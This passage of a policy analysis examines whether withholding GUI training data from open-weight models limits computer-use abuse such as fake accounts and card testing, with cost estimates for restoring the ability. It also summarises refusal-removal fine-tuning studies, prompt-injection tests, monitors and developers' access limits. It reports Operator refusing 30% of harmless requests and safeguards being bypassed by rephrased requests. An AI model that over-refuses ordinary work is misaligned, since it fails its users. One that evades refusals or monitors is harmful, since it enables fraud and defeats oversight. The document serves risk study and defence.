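A developer could test whether withholding worked in four steps.

1. **Train a matched model.** Take two copies of the model from just before GUI data would enter training. Give one the GUI data and the other the same amount of other data, and keep everything else the same. If the developer withholds data only in post-training, the two copies can share the expensive pretraining. A smaller pair is cheaper, but may not predict how a large model behaves.
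2. **Test each ability separately.** Ask questions about screenshots to test reading, and use labelled screenshots to test grounding. To test planning, supply a correct list of the elements on each screen so that the model never has to point.
3. **Run whole tasks in several set-ups.** Use screenshots alone, then a text list of elements, then a terminal with browser automation, and finally screenshots with an open grounding model. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) follows the same principle for business software: it keeps the model fixed and changes only how the agent interacts.
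4. **Set the threshold in advance.** Decide which score would count as success before seeing any results, because almost any drop can look impressive afterwards.

The whole tasks should include harmless versions of the likely abuses, such as opening accounts on a dummy site or paying with test card numbers in a mock shop. The developer should also run them on a version of the model trained not to refuse, because a refusal may otherwise look like inability.

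Tests need good tools and prompts because a poor set-up can hide much of what a model can do. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the prepared commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the graders checked. When the team added the missing commands, the command-line score rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. The original score clearly understated the model's ability, though 69.3% is an upper estimate because the team chose the additions using the graders' requirements.

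The surrounding program can affect scores even more. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent program, and 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. GPT-5.5 passed 35.1% in Codex CLI and 14.9% in Claude Code. A developer that tested its model only in a program unfamiliar to the model might mistake a drop caused by the program for an effect of withholding data. In the screen-only runs, screenshots filled the models' available input before the task was over, so those scores of 1.8% or less reflect a memory limit as well as GUI skill.

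Grounding scores can also mislead. Gupta and colleagues reported 87.9% on ScreenSpot v2 for OpenAI's early computer-use model, while Xie and colleagues list Operator, the product built on it, at 70.5%. In Xie and colleagues' results, Operator found 90.2% of text targets on desktop screens but 47.3% on phones, so its average would badly understate its ability to fill in a form on a desktop website. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can identify the right element and still fail because its click lands slightly off. *WebFovea* (2026) treats the same problem on live websites as a fault in the path between the model's decision and the page. A user could fix some of these misses with better software, without changing the model.

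Scripts can replace much of the clicking in nearly half of OSWorld's tasks, so a model with almost no GUI skill could still get a respectable score. The separate tests of reading, grounding and planning would show that the missing data had an effect, but the whole-task score would suggest that it might not matter.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer runs 300 short tasks and gets these results:

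| Set-up | Trained with GUI data | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | 75% | 12% |
| Text list of elements | 78% | 61% |
| Screenshots with an open grounding model | 76% | 58% |
| Terminal and browser automation | 80% | 74% |

A person misusing the model would choose whichever set-up works best, so the relevant drop is from 80% to 74%, rather than the 63 percentage points in the first row. With 300 tasks, chance alone could produce a difference of six or seven points between two equally good models, so the developer would have no good evidence that withholding the data had made the model less useful for these tasks.

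The threshold should depend on the best open model, since abusers can switch to it. If that model completes 73% of the same tasks, the developer might require the new model's best result to be no higher. Here the new model misses the target by one point, which is well within the test's margin of error. The developer would need more tasks or a stricter target, such as 65%, to be reasonably sure that the new model is no better at these tasks than the open one.

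The developer should also compare the cost per success, since cheap scripts allow many more attempts than an agent that processes dozens of screenshots per task.

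## Estimating how cheaply others can restore the ability

Withholding GUI data from an open-weight model limits misuse only until someone with enough money has a reason to retrain it. Researchers regularly train models to use computers for ordinary purposes, and their published results give a rough idea of the cost. But the models they started from had probably been trained on some GUI data already, so the results are an imperfect guide to the cost of retraining a model that has had none.

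### Scores before and after GUI training

The OpenCUA project published the most detail about its training. Wang and colleagues trained five general vision models on recordings of people using computers. The largest, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, completed 5.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified before this training and 45.0% after.

Four later projects started from models that could already use a computer to some degree:

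- Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, describe a dataset of 93,000 trajectories that NVIDIA produced without human recordings. One model, Kimi K2.5, invented the tasks, checked that they were possible and carried them out.
- Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, describe how they trained SCOPE, the small open agent that avoided far more OS-BLIND attacks than its rivals.
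- Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, had AI coding agents build practice tasks with automatic checkers. The tasks cover 16 desktop programs and 94 imitation web applications.
- Lu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-CUA*, report a much larger effort by XLANG Lab and the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba.

The table gives the share of OSWorld tasks completed. The SCOPE and ProCUA-SFT teams label their results "OSWorld", and the others used OSWorld-Verified.

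| Project | Starting model | GUI training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | Kimi-VL-A3B | 27,804 trajectories | 10.3% | 19.9% |
| OpenCUA | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 41,428 trajectories | 3.9% | 34.8% |
| OpenCUA | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | A larger set, including 8,000 trajectories from an AI agent | 5.0% | 45.0% |
| ProCUA-SFT | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 93,000 trajectories | 26.3% | 45.0% |
| SCOPE | Qwen3.5-9B | 2,740 trajectories, then 961 practice tasks | 41.8% | 54.2% |
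| CUA-Gym | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3,578 trajectories, then 10,858 practice tasks | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| CUA-Gym | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | The same | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-CUA | A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model | Human trajectories and about 40,000 practice tasks | 73.3% | 86.2% |

The "before" score for Qwen-CUA belongs to Qwen3.7, a general model from the same company, because Qwen-CUA itself started from an intermediate checkpoint.

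Data used to be the main obstacle to this kind of training, but that is changing quickly because a capable agent can now produce the examples. Kang and colleagues had a stronger Qwen model attempt 4,344 tasks and kept 2,199 successful recordings. CUA-Gym used recordings from Claude Sonnet 4.6. A closed model's developer could notice such use and ban the customer, but nobody can do that to a person running an open model like Kimi K2.5.

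Someone restoring the ability may not need new recordings. For *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took about 9,000 trajectories from existing public collections, filtered out poor examples and added longer written reasoning. Training on the resulting 81,000 steps raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 12.2 points on AndroidWorld, 8.7 on Online-Mind2Web and 11.3 on WebArena-Lite-v2. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 15.6, 4.0 and 12.5 points. The team ran its reinforcement learning on recorded steps instead of live software, which avoided the cost of running many virtual computers.

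### What the starting models already knew

These projects mostly measured what it takes to improve an existing agent. None of the teams says how much GUI data its starting model had seen, so starting scores are the best available clue, and most of them are high. Qwen3.5-9B completes 41.8% of OSWorld, so it has almost certainly had substantial GUI training. ByteDance built UI-TARS-1.5 for computer use. Lu and colleagues began each round of fine-tuning from a checkpoint that had already been through mid-training, which probably included grounding data.

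The Qwen2.5-VL models, which could find buttons but hardly ever finish a task, are closer to the case of interest. Even so, Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose a correct next action 64.8% of the time on 100 recorded tasks that Wang and colleagues had kept out of training. OpenCUA-32B, which the team built from it, did so 79.1% of the time.

That difference is enough to greatly change how many tasks a model completes. If every task had ten steps and all of them had to be right, the first model would complete about 1% of tasks (0.648¹⁰) and the second about 10% (0.791¹⁰). Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the model had to learn less than the jump from 3.9% to 34.8% on OSWorld-Verified implies.

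SCOPE's training is another sign that its starting model already had the basic skills. Kang and colleagues froze the model's image-processing part and trained only the rest, so the model must already have been able to see buttons and fields well enough. A model without GUI data might first need more training in grounding. Wang and colleagues included such a stage for OpenCUA-32B, training it on 35 billion tokens of general text, images and grounding examples before training it mainly on trajectories.

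Restoring the ability could be easier than the older results suggest. A model released today would be much better at planning than Qwen2.5-VL, and Zhang and colleagues found that training in maths and code helps a model learn from GUI recordings. A user could also skip the grounding stage by attaching a separate grounding model.

The biology results don't establish how hard it would be to teach the ability to a model that lacks it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens, but Wang and colleagues trained Kimi-VL-A3B on 20 billion tokens, more than sixty times as many.

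### When more GUI data makes a model worse

Attempts to restore the ability can also fail. Jung and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on AgentNet, the OpenCUA project's collection of human recordings and the largest public dataset of its kind, but the model's OSWorld score fell from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. When they trained the same model on their own synthetic data, the score rose to 45.0%.

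Length of training doesn't explain the difference. The AgentNet run lasted about 750 steps, and after about 700 steps on the synthetic data, the model scored 27.3%, slightly above its starting score. But even the synthetic data lowered the score at first. The earliest reported score from that run is 11.7%, so someone who stopped early would have concluded that the data was useless.

Jung and colleagues suggest several reasons for AgentNet's poor result:

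- The human recordings contain mistakes, and most of them stay within one program.
- They are shorter, with an average of about 19 steps against 30 in the synthetic data.
- Clicks make up 63% of their actions, against 41% in the synthetic data, which relies more on typing and keyboard shortcuts. A shortcut can't miss its target by a few pixels.
- The synthetic tasks use office programs heavily, as OSWorld does.

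The last reason is that some of the synthetic tasks began from OSWorld's own example set-ups, so part of the advantage may come from training on material similar to the test. A person who wanted an agent for sign-up forms might see a smaller difference between the two datasets.

The choice of training examples also mattered. Jung and colleagues compared ways of selecting examples from a pool of about 112,000 trajectories, using the same amount of training for each. Models trained on examples covering many combinations of programs scored 30.9%. Those trained on a balanced mix of action types scored 24.9%, which was worse than with no special selection.

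Wang and colleagues had earlier achieved large gains by training the OpenCUA models on AgentNet, but they also added written reasoning and general data and left out incorrect steps. Jung and colleagues don't mention adding general data. They also started with a finished agent, which had learned behavior that further training could disrupt, whereas Qwen2.5-VL had very little OSWorld performance to lose. The fall from 26.3% is therefore good evidence that careless training can ruin an agent, but weaker evidence that AgentNet would fail on a model without GUI training.

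This difficulty makes withholding somewhat more effective, since a person with little experience training models could easily waste several runs. The effect is shrinking because NVIDIA has released the better dataset and both teams have explained what worked.

### The price of a training run

Wang and colleagues report enough detail for a cost estimate. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B, an older and smaller general model, on 96 A100 graphics processors for about 45 hours. A short grounding stage came first, with 400 steps against 3,400 in the main run. Assume that the steps in both stages took equally long and that renting an A100 costs $2 an hour:

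- The main run took 96 × 45 = 4,320 GPU-hours.
- The grounding stage took about 400 ÷ 3,400 × 4,320 = 508 GPU-hours.
- The total is about 4,830 GPU-hours, which costs about $9,700.

This model completed 23.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified. Wang and colleagues do not give its score before training. Zhang and colleagues suspected that Qwen2-VL had already learned from GUI screenshots.

The same assumed price gives these figures for other OpenCUA models:

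| Model | A100 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-A3B | 960 | $1,900 | 19.9% |
| OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B | 4,830 | $9,700 | 23.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 24,600 | $49,000 | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-72B | About 336,000 (estimated) | $670,000 | 45.0% |

The last row is an estimate because Wang and colleagues give the number of processors for that model but not the training time. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters multiplied by training tokens. OpenCUA-72B has about 10.3 times as many parameters as OpenCUA-7B and trained on 1.33 times as many tokens, so it probably needed about 13.7 times as many GPU-hours.

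These estimates may be higher than what a restorer would need to spend, because 60% of OpenCUA-7B's training mixture was general data. That data helps keep the model useful for other work, which may not matter to someone who only wants it to fill in forms.

The figures also leave out failed attempts, staff and data. If a restorer needed five tries at the $9,700 run, the total would be about $48,000. The AgentNet dataset is free to download, but a restorer who had to recreate it would face a large bill. If recording and checking one task takes ten minutes, its 22,625 tasks would take about 3,800 hours, or $57,000 at $15 an hour.

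The final round of reinforcement learning for Qwen-CUA, a top-scoring model, used 512 H200 GPUs for about five days. That comes to 61,440 GPU-hours, or about $246,000 at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour. The round raised the model's score on the team's own held-out tasks from 73.4% to 77.0%. The total cost was much higher, because the team ran several rounds of training and had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors for running the practice computers.

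An abuser is unlikely to need those last few points, since a cheap model can try again when it fails. OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B completed 18.4% of OSWorld tasks in a single attempt of up to 50 actions, and 39.2% at least once in 16 attempts. If every task had an 18.4% chance of success on each attempt, the model would have completed about 96% of them within 16 attempts. It evidently kept failing the same tasks, so retrying can't fully make up for missing skill.

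A bill of $9,700 is high for one person testing stolen cards, but not for an organised group. If each success earned the group $20, 485 successes would pay for the run. Only one person or company has to pay, and they need not be criminals. A company or hobbyist might restore a model's ability for office work and publish the weights, and everyone else could then download the model without paying for the training. People already share versions of open models with the refusals removed.

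Many abusers would not need to restore the ability, because capable agents are already free. Qwen-CUA scores higher on OSWorld-Verified than any of the open models discussed earlier, and it has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to AlphaNeural, which hosts a copy of its model card. However, its weights are about 807 GB, and the suggested set-up needs eight high-memory processors. Restoration makes sense mainly when a new model offers something existing agents lack, such as better planning or a much lower running cost.

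### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

Before releasing a model, a developer can retrain it to test what outsiders could do with it. OpenAI did this in biology and hacking with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight gpt-oss models it published in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method "malicious fine-tuning".

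The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, a strong system for reinforcement learning and a seven-figure computing budget. This attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could train a finished one much further. The study had three parts:

1. **Remove the refusals.** The team used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.
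2. **Train the dangerous skill.** For biology, the model practised with a web browser on specialist questions and on finding errors in laboratory procedures. For hacking, it practised on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to break into a test system.
3. **Compare the result with other models.** The team tested the retrained model against three open models and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold.

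The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest open model, but another open model came close on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what open models could do. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

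The team deliberately gave gpt-oss extra training and tools but tested the other open models largely as they were, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add. For a safety decision, overestimating this is better than underestimating it.

The study also includes a small test of partial withholding. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way, and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data apparently had little effect. Removing a modest share of GUI data might be equally ineffective, though the study can't show what near-total removal would do.

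Nobody seems to have published a GUI version of this study. To run one, the developer would take the model that lacks GUI data, remove its refusals, and train it on public trajectories and practice tasks. The developer would then test it on mock sign-up and checkout pages and on ordinary computer tasks.

The main result should be a curve of ability against spending. OpenAI's attacker with a seven-figure budget is appropriate for biological weapons, where one success could be catastrophic. Fake accounts and card testing are more common crimes with smaller rewards, so the developer should also test what an attacker could achieve with $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000. In the invented test results from the previous section, withholding lowered the screenshot-only score from 75% to 12%. If $10,000 of training then raised it to 55%, an attacker with that budget would still be 20 points below the original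 score. If it raised the score to 74%, withholding would provide almost no protection against that attacker.

The developer should compare each point on the curve with the best open agent, preferably after giving that agent the same extra training. It should also record the cost of running the restored model, because a small model that matches an existing agent at a tenth of the cost could still increase abuse.

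A stronger form of withholding would be to release a model that can't process images at all. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both models as text-only. To make such a model use screenshots, someone would have to add and train an image-processing component, which is more work than teaching an existing vision model to click. However, withholding vision wouldn't rule out computer use, because Lai and colleagues showed that a text-only agent can still do well with prepared functions. It would also deprive honest users of image understanding.

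### Restored models without safety training for GUIs

Withholding GUI training data could have a harmful side effect if other people restore the ability without teaching the model when to stop. A developer that trains computer use itself can include examples of refusing a harmful task or avoiding a fake login page, but an outsider who cares only about the benchmark score may leave them out.

SCOPE gives a direct measure of what such training adds. Kang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on different mixtures of three kinds of example: ordinary tasks, tasks in which the agent avoids a hazard and still finishes, and refusals. They tested each version on OSWorld and on OS-BLIND, the benchmark in which harmless-looking requests can lead to harm:

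| Training | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Training on ordinary tasks made the agent more capable but hardly any safer. Nearly all of the improvement in safety came from 81 refusals, about 3% of the trajectories. However, OS-BLIND's scoring doesn't separate deliberate refusals from failures, so the 66.3% may include some tasks the agent attempted but failed to complete.

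When Kang and colleagues replaced the hazard examples with additional refusals, the agent avoided about as many attacks but completed only 43.2% of OSWorld tasks.

Qwen3.5-9B, in the first row of the table, could already use a computer when its developer released it, and it avoided only 5.0% of the attacks. A restored model with no GUI safety training would therefore be no worse at avoiding attacks than some agents that developers have released. Withholding GUI data makes honest users less safe only if the developer would otherwise have included good safety training.

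Other evidence suggests that an agent's resistance to some attacks can improve along with its ability. On RedTeamCUA, a test of malicious instructions hidden in websites and messages, attacks succeeded against Qwen-CUA in 16.4% of cases, compared with 36.6% for Qwen3.7. Lu and colleagues warn that failed tasks can make an agent look more resistant than it is. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more tasks than Qwen-CUA, yet attacks succeeded against it in only 0.7% of cases.

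Honest users of restored models are the most exposed to this side effect, because their agents might type a password into a fake page or obey an instruction hidden in an email. It doesn't hurt criminals, who would remove the refusals anyway. A well-meaning restorer can reduce the danger cheaply by adding the examples that Kang and colleagues released.

The original developer might also be able to help, while still withholding GUI data, by including refusal examples in post-training. Each example can show the model a screen and a harmful request, followed by a written refusal, and need not teach it where to click. These refusals may survive when someone else adds the GUI skill. SCOPE provides some evidence for this, since the share of attacks it avoided fell by only two points after later practice on 961 ordinary tasks. But SCOPE had learned its refusals alongside ordinary computer tasks,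 and a full restoration would involve much more training. A developer could test this by restoring the GUI skill in two copies of its model, one with the refusal examples and one without, and running both on OS-BLIND.

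## Limiting access instead of ability

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can teach it to use a computer and then restrict how people use that ability. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did this with their early computer-use models, and their documents contain most of the published evidence on how well such restrictions work.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) divides the risks of the company's first computer-use agent by source: the user may ask for something harmful, the model may make a mistake, or a website may try to manipulate the model. Withholding GUI data is mainly a response to harmful users. Much of the published testing covers mistakes and manipulative websites, so an impressive result may have little to do with user misuse such as creating fake accounts or using stolen cards.

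### A separate computer-use model

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent with its own specialised model. In March, it began offering that model to outside programmers as computer-use-preview. Google took a similar approach in October. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), the company started from its general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and added post-training in interface control. Google in effect withheld this extra training from customers of the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it did not describe this as a safety measure.

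Keeping computer use in a separate model lets a developer apply strict rules to it without affecting other customers. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) described a safety system outside the model that assessed each proposed action before the customer's program carried it out. Programmers could also remove actions from the list available to the model. However, a customer whose task mixes screen work with other work may need two models.

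Neither company measured how much misuse the separation prevented. Google's model card does not give the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the same tests, so it does not show how much ability that model lacked. The model did have some ability, since it had already done well as a planner with specialised models assisting it.

Google also used the separation to justify less testing. Because people could use the model only to control browsers and phones, the company decided that its framework for assessing severe risks did not apply. That reasoning is weak, since an agent in a browser can reach almost any online service. OpenAI did test Operator for severe risks. It evaluated biological design and the model's ability to acquire resources and copy itself, and rated both risks low.

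### Small groups of testers

OpenAI first gave Operator to a small group of users so it could monitor them closely. For the API, it selected developers from tiers 3 to 5, which depend mainly on how much a customer has paid. Anthropic was similarly cautious with a browser extension in August 2025. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers to the company's Max plan and a waiting list for others.

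A small trial limits the number of attempts at abuse, which is N in the formula for marginal risk. It works even if the developer can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. However, honest people outside the trial have to wait for access. Misuse during the trial is also a poor predictor of later misuse, because criminals are unlikely to volunteer for close observation. Neither company published a count of the misuse it found among its testers.

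### Refusals, confirmations and monitoring

OpenAI published the most complete measurements of these safeguards. In May 2025 it replaced the model behind Operator with a version of o3, a stronger reasoning model, and repeated several tests. OpenAI (2025) gives both sets of results:

| Test | Original Operator | o3 Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Refused illicit activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refused prohibited financial activities | 97% | 100% |
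| Refused harmless requests | 30% | 13% |
| Asked for confirmation when it should | 92% | 94% |
| Susceptible to malicious instructions on the screen | 23% | 20% |

Only the refusal tests bear on harmful users. The original model refused nearly all harmful requests, but it also refused three in ten harmless ones. The o3 version did better on both kinds of request.

A persistent abuser would probably succeed more often than these figures suggest. hCaptcha later got ChatGPT Atlas, another OpenAI browser agent, to complete most of the abusive scenarios it tried, partly by rephrasing refused requests. The API is even harder to protect because customers can rewrite the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. OpenAI warned that this makes refusals easier to bypass, and that the API could allow automated spam or fraud at greater volume.

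Confirmations mainly protect honest users from the model's mistakes. Operator was supposed to ask before it bought something, sent an email or deleted files. When OpenAI ran the model on 100 ordinary requests without safeguards, it made 13 mistakes, five of which were serious or hard to undo, such as sending an email to the wrong person. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

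A fraudster who is asked to approve an agent's action will approve it. Suppose someone wants 500 accounts and takes two minutes to open each by hand, which is nearly 17 hours in total. If an agent opens them and asks for one approval per account, at ten seconds each, the person spends about 83 minutes and still saves more than 90% of the labour. Honest users may also approve actions carelessly. SiliconANGLE (2025) warned of automation bias, in which people get used to a prompt and stop reading it.

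Rate limits are a better defence against bulk abuse. OpenAI applied them to o3 Operator "at various levels" but did not publish the numbers. If a user could open only 20 accounts a day, the same 500 would take 25 days. The fraudster could buy more subscriptions, but that costs money and gives the developer more to detect. Legitimate customers with large jobs, such as testing a sign-up page hundreds of times, would hit the same limit.

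Operator also had a monitor that checked each screen for malicious instructions and paused the agent if it found any. The monitor caught all but one of 77 attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If those errors were independent, a task with 30 screens would have about a 10% chance of a needless pause. After testers found new attacks, OpenAI updated the monitor and raised its detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day.

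That kind of rapid repair is an advantage of hosting the model. But the monitor looked for attacks on the user. OpenAI used separate human and automated review to find fraud, and published no detection rate for it. A single sign-up screen reveals little, so a useful fraud monitor would have to track how many accounts each customer had opened.

### Removing other tools

The o3 version of Operator could write code but had no built-in terminal or other place to run it. OpenAI mentioned this when explaining why the model stayed below its threshold for dangerous capabilities.

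Tests of the original Operator give some idea of how the lack of a terminal limits a model. Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, or 30% with more detailed prompts, while GPT-4o, presumably working through text commands, succeeded in 86%. Operator repeatedly made mistakes when copying long strings of characters from the screen.

It did much better when asked to register with a cloud provider and start a rented machine through the browser, succeeding in 60% of attempts, and in 80% with more detailed prompts. Withholding GUI data is supposed to prevent abuses such as opening accounts, but removing the terminal would do little against this one because it can be done in the browser. Removing the terminal would also cost honest users time and money, since code tools are often cheaper than clicking.

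An API customer can easily get around this restriction, because the customer's own program runs the computer and can include a terminal even if the developer's product does not.

### Blocking sites and apps

OpenAI blocked Operator from visiting sites that could enable activities OpenAI's policies prohibit. It also trained the model to refuse banking transactions and other high-stakes tasks, and the model refused 94% of the time in a test with synthetic examples. On sites such as email services, Operator paused whenever the user stopped watching. In its Chrome trial, Anthropic blocked access to financial services, adult content and pirated material.

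These categories fit the common abuses badly. Someone testing stolen cards uses the checkout of an ordinary shop, and someone opening fake accounts uses social networks and email services. A developer can't block those sites without making the agent useless. When Anthropic introduced computer use in 2024, it chose limits that matched the abuses more closely, with systems to steer Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites. It published no measurement of how well these systems worked.

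Anthropic has tested the Chrome extension's safeguards, but against a different problem from deliberate misuse by users. Before the trial began, it tried 123 attacks that hid malicious instructions in emails and web pages. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. The test covered all the safeguards together, so it can't show how much the site blocks contributed.

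ByteDance had to limit what its phone assistant could do within days of the phone's launch. In early December 2025, ZTE began selling the Nubia M153, whose built-in assistant, ByteDance's Doubao, could operate other companies' apps. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) reports that some owners could then no longer log in to WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, and that restrictions soon spread to the shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and a popular game. ByteDance disabled Doubao's control of WeChat and later limited its use in financial and gaming apps.

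TMTPost's *AI Assistant “Doubao” to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025) reports that the company presented the later limits as a way to curb misuse. China Daily (2025) lists three limits: no automated collection of points and rewards, tighter restrictions in banking and payment apps, and no AI play in some competitive games. The rule on rewards is unusual because it prohibits a type of activity close to fake engagement in apps the assistant can otherwise use. None of these reports includes figures on misuse before or after the limits.

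The apps' own blocks suggest a defence that doesn't depend on the model's developer. A website can reject an agent whether its model is closed or open, but only if it can recognise the agent. The Doubao phone was a single, identifiable device, yet Sacks (2026) reports in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. An open-weight agent on an ordinary computer would presumably be harder to spot.

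### From separate models to general ones

From the start, Anthropic built computer use into its general model, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than a separate one. OpenAI and Google added it to their general models in 2026.

In March, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* described the model as the company's first general-purpose model with native computer use. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, but OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had already scored 74.0% with full-resolution screenshots. The release therefore changed how OpenAI offered computer use more than it improved the ability. OpenAI also reports 47.3% for the older GPT-5.2, while Wizwand's list gives 8.6%. The lower figure therefore probably reflects a poor test set-up and is not good evidence that strong general models lack computer-use skill.

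In June, Google built computer use into its main Flash model, covering desktops as well as browsers and phones (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*). In July, OpenAI shut down computer-use-preview. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a general model, GPT-5.6 Terra, as the substitute.

The limits loosened along the way:

| Developer | Early limits | Limits in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
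| OpenAI, API | Separate model for selected developers | General model; developers can set their own confirmation rules |
| Google, API | Separate model; developers may not bypass required confirmations | Built into a general model; optional safeguards for confirmations and malicious instructions |
| Anthropic, Chrome extension | 1,000 testers; financial, adult and pirated sites blocked | All paid plans; adult and pirated sites blocked; financial sites need permission |

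It is unclear whether Google's earlier contract rule on confirmations still applies alongside the optional confirmations. OpenAI still limits access to other abilities of its general models. For example, it restricted some of GPT-5.4's cybersecurity uses to trusted customers, but the announcement describes no such restriction on controlling a screen.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* is the most detailed list of current limits. The company prohibits Claude from trading stocks, bypassing CAPTCHAs and collecting images of faces. By default, software now screens each action in the extension's side panel and prompts the user only if something looks unsafe. Organisations can also restrict Claude to a list of approved sites. Some of the rules are less strict than they appear, since the article lists entering sensitive data both as prohibited and as an action that needs confirmation.

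Anthropic reports that attacks through malicious instructions now succeed less than 0.08% of the time in its internal tests. Those tests differ from the 2025 ones, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest a large improvement. This is a good reason to let more honest users onto more sites, but it doesn't show whether the extension's users are honest, and Anthropic offers no similar figure for deliberate misuse.

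### Introducing the ability early

Anthropic gave a safety argument for releasing computer use in 2024. It considered the skill mainly a way for a model to apply abilities it already had. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed only the company's Level 2 safeguards, which are for models that do not pose catastrophic risks. Later models would need stricter safeguards, and first adding computer use to one of them would be more dangerous. Anthropic therefore judged it better to start early and deal with safety problems "before the stakes are too high".

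The time available was short. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that by July 2025, nine months after the computer-use release, Anthropic had flagged Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic made some progress in that time. Before the Chrome trial, it tested browser-specific attacks, such as malicious form fields that people can't see. Its new safeguards cut the success rate of four such types of attack from 35.7% to 0%.

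There are several reasons to doubt the argument, however:

- Most of what Anthropic reported learning concerned attacks on users. As late as February 2026, its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found kinds of misuse in GUIs that were rarer in chat.
- The ability did not stay weak. Claude's OSWorld scores rose from far below the human level in 2024 to above it in 2026. By then customers had built products on the skill, which makes it much harder to withdraw.
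- A gated model can help others build one with no gate, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did for the CUA-Gym team.

Anthropic's argument also assumes that the developer would eventually add computer use anyway. If so, starting with a weak model is sensible. But a developer that could do without the skill could choose never to add it, and the argument doesn't address that option. Nor does the argument apply to open weights, because a developer that discovers a problem after release can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

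### Staged release since GPT-2

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps, each depending on evidence from the one before. OpenAI tried this with GPT-2 in 2019. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the company announced the model in February but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version over fears of misuse. From May it released progressively larger versions, ending with the full model in November.

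The feared harms did not appear, which The Decoder attributes partly to similar models having become available. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, argued at the time that the delay had not been very useful because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent. The objection about replication applies even more strongly to computer use today, because anyone can download Kimi K2.6.

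For several years, developers preferred to add safeguards and release their models widely. Restricted access returned in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Those organisations could repair their systems before criminals had a comparable model. Early access to a computer-use model could help similarly if shops and social networks used it to test their own sign-up and payment pages.

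In 2026, Thinking Machines described a fuller sequence in which a developer first gives API access to a limited group, then offers monitored access to everyone, and may eventually release the weights. Hosted fine-tuning, which the company sells as Tinker, comes between API access and open weights. Özcan and colleagues add another possible step, in which only verified researchers can download the model. They compare this to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which screen applicants for data.

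The steps differ in what the developer can take back:

| Step | What the user gets | What the developer can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Limited API access | Answers from a hosted model | All further access |
| Monitored general access | The same, for anyone who signs up | All further access, though many customers may depend on it |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A private version on the developer's servers | New training and use of the private version |
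| Verified download | The weights, under agreed conditions | Future downloads, but not copies already made |
| Open weights | The weights, with no screening of users | Nothing that reliably affects existing copies |

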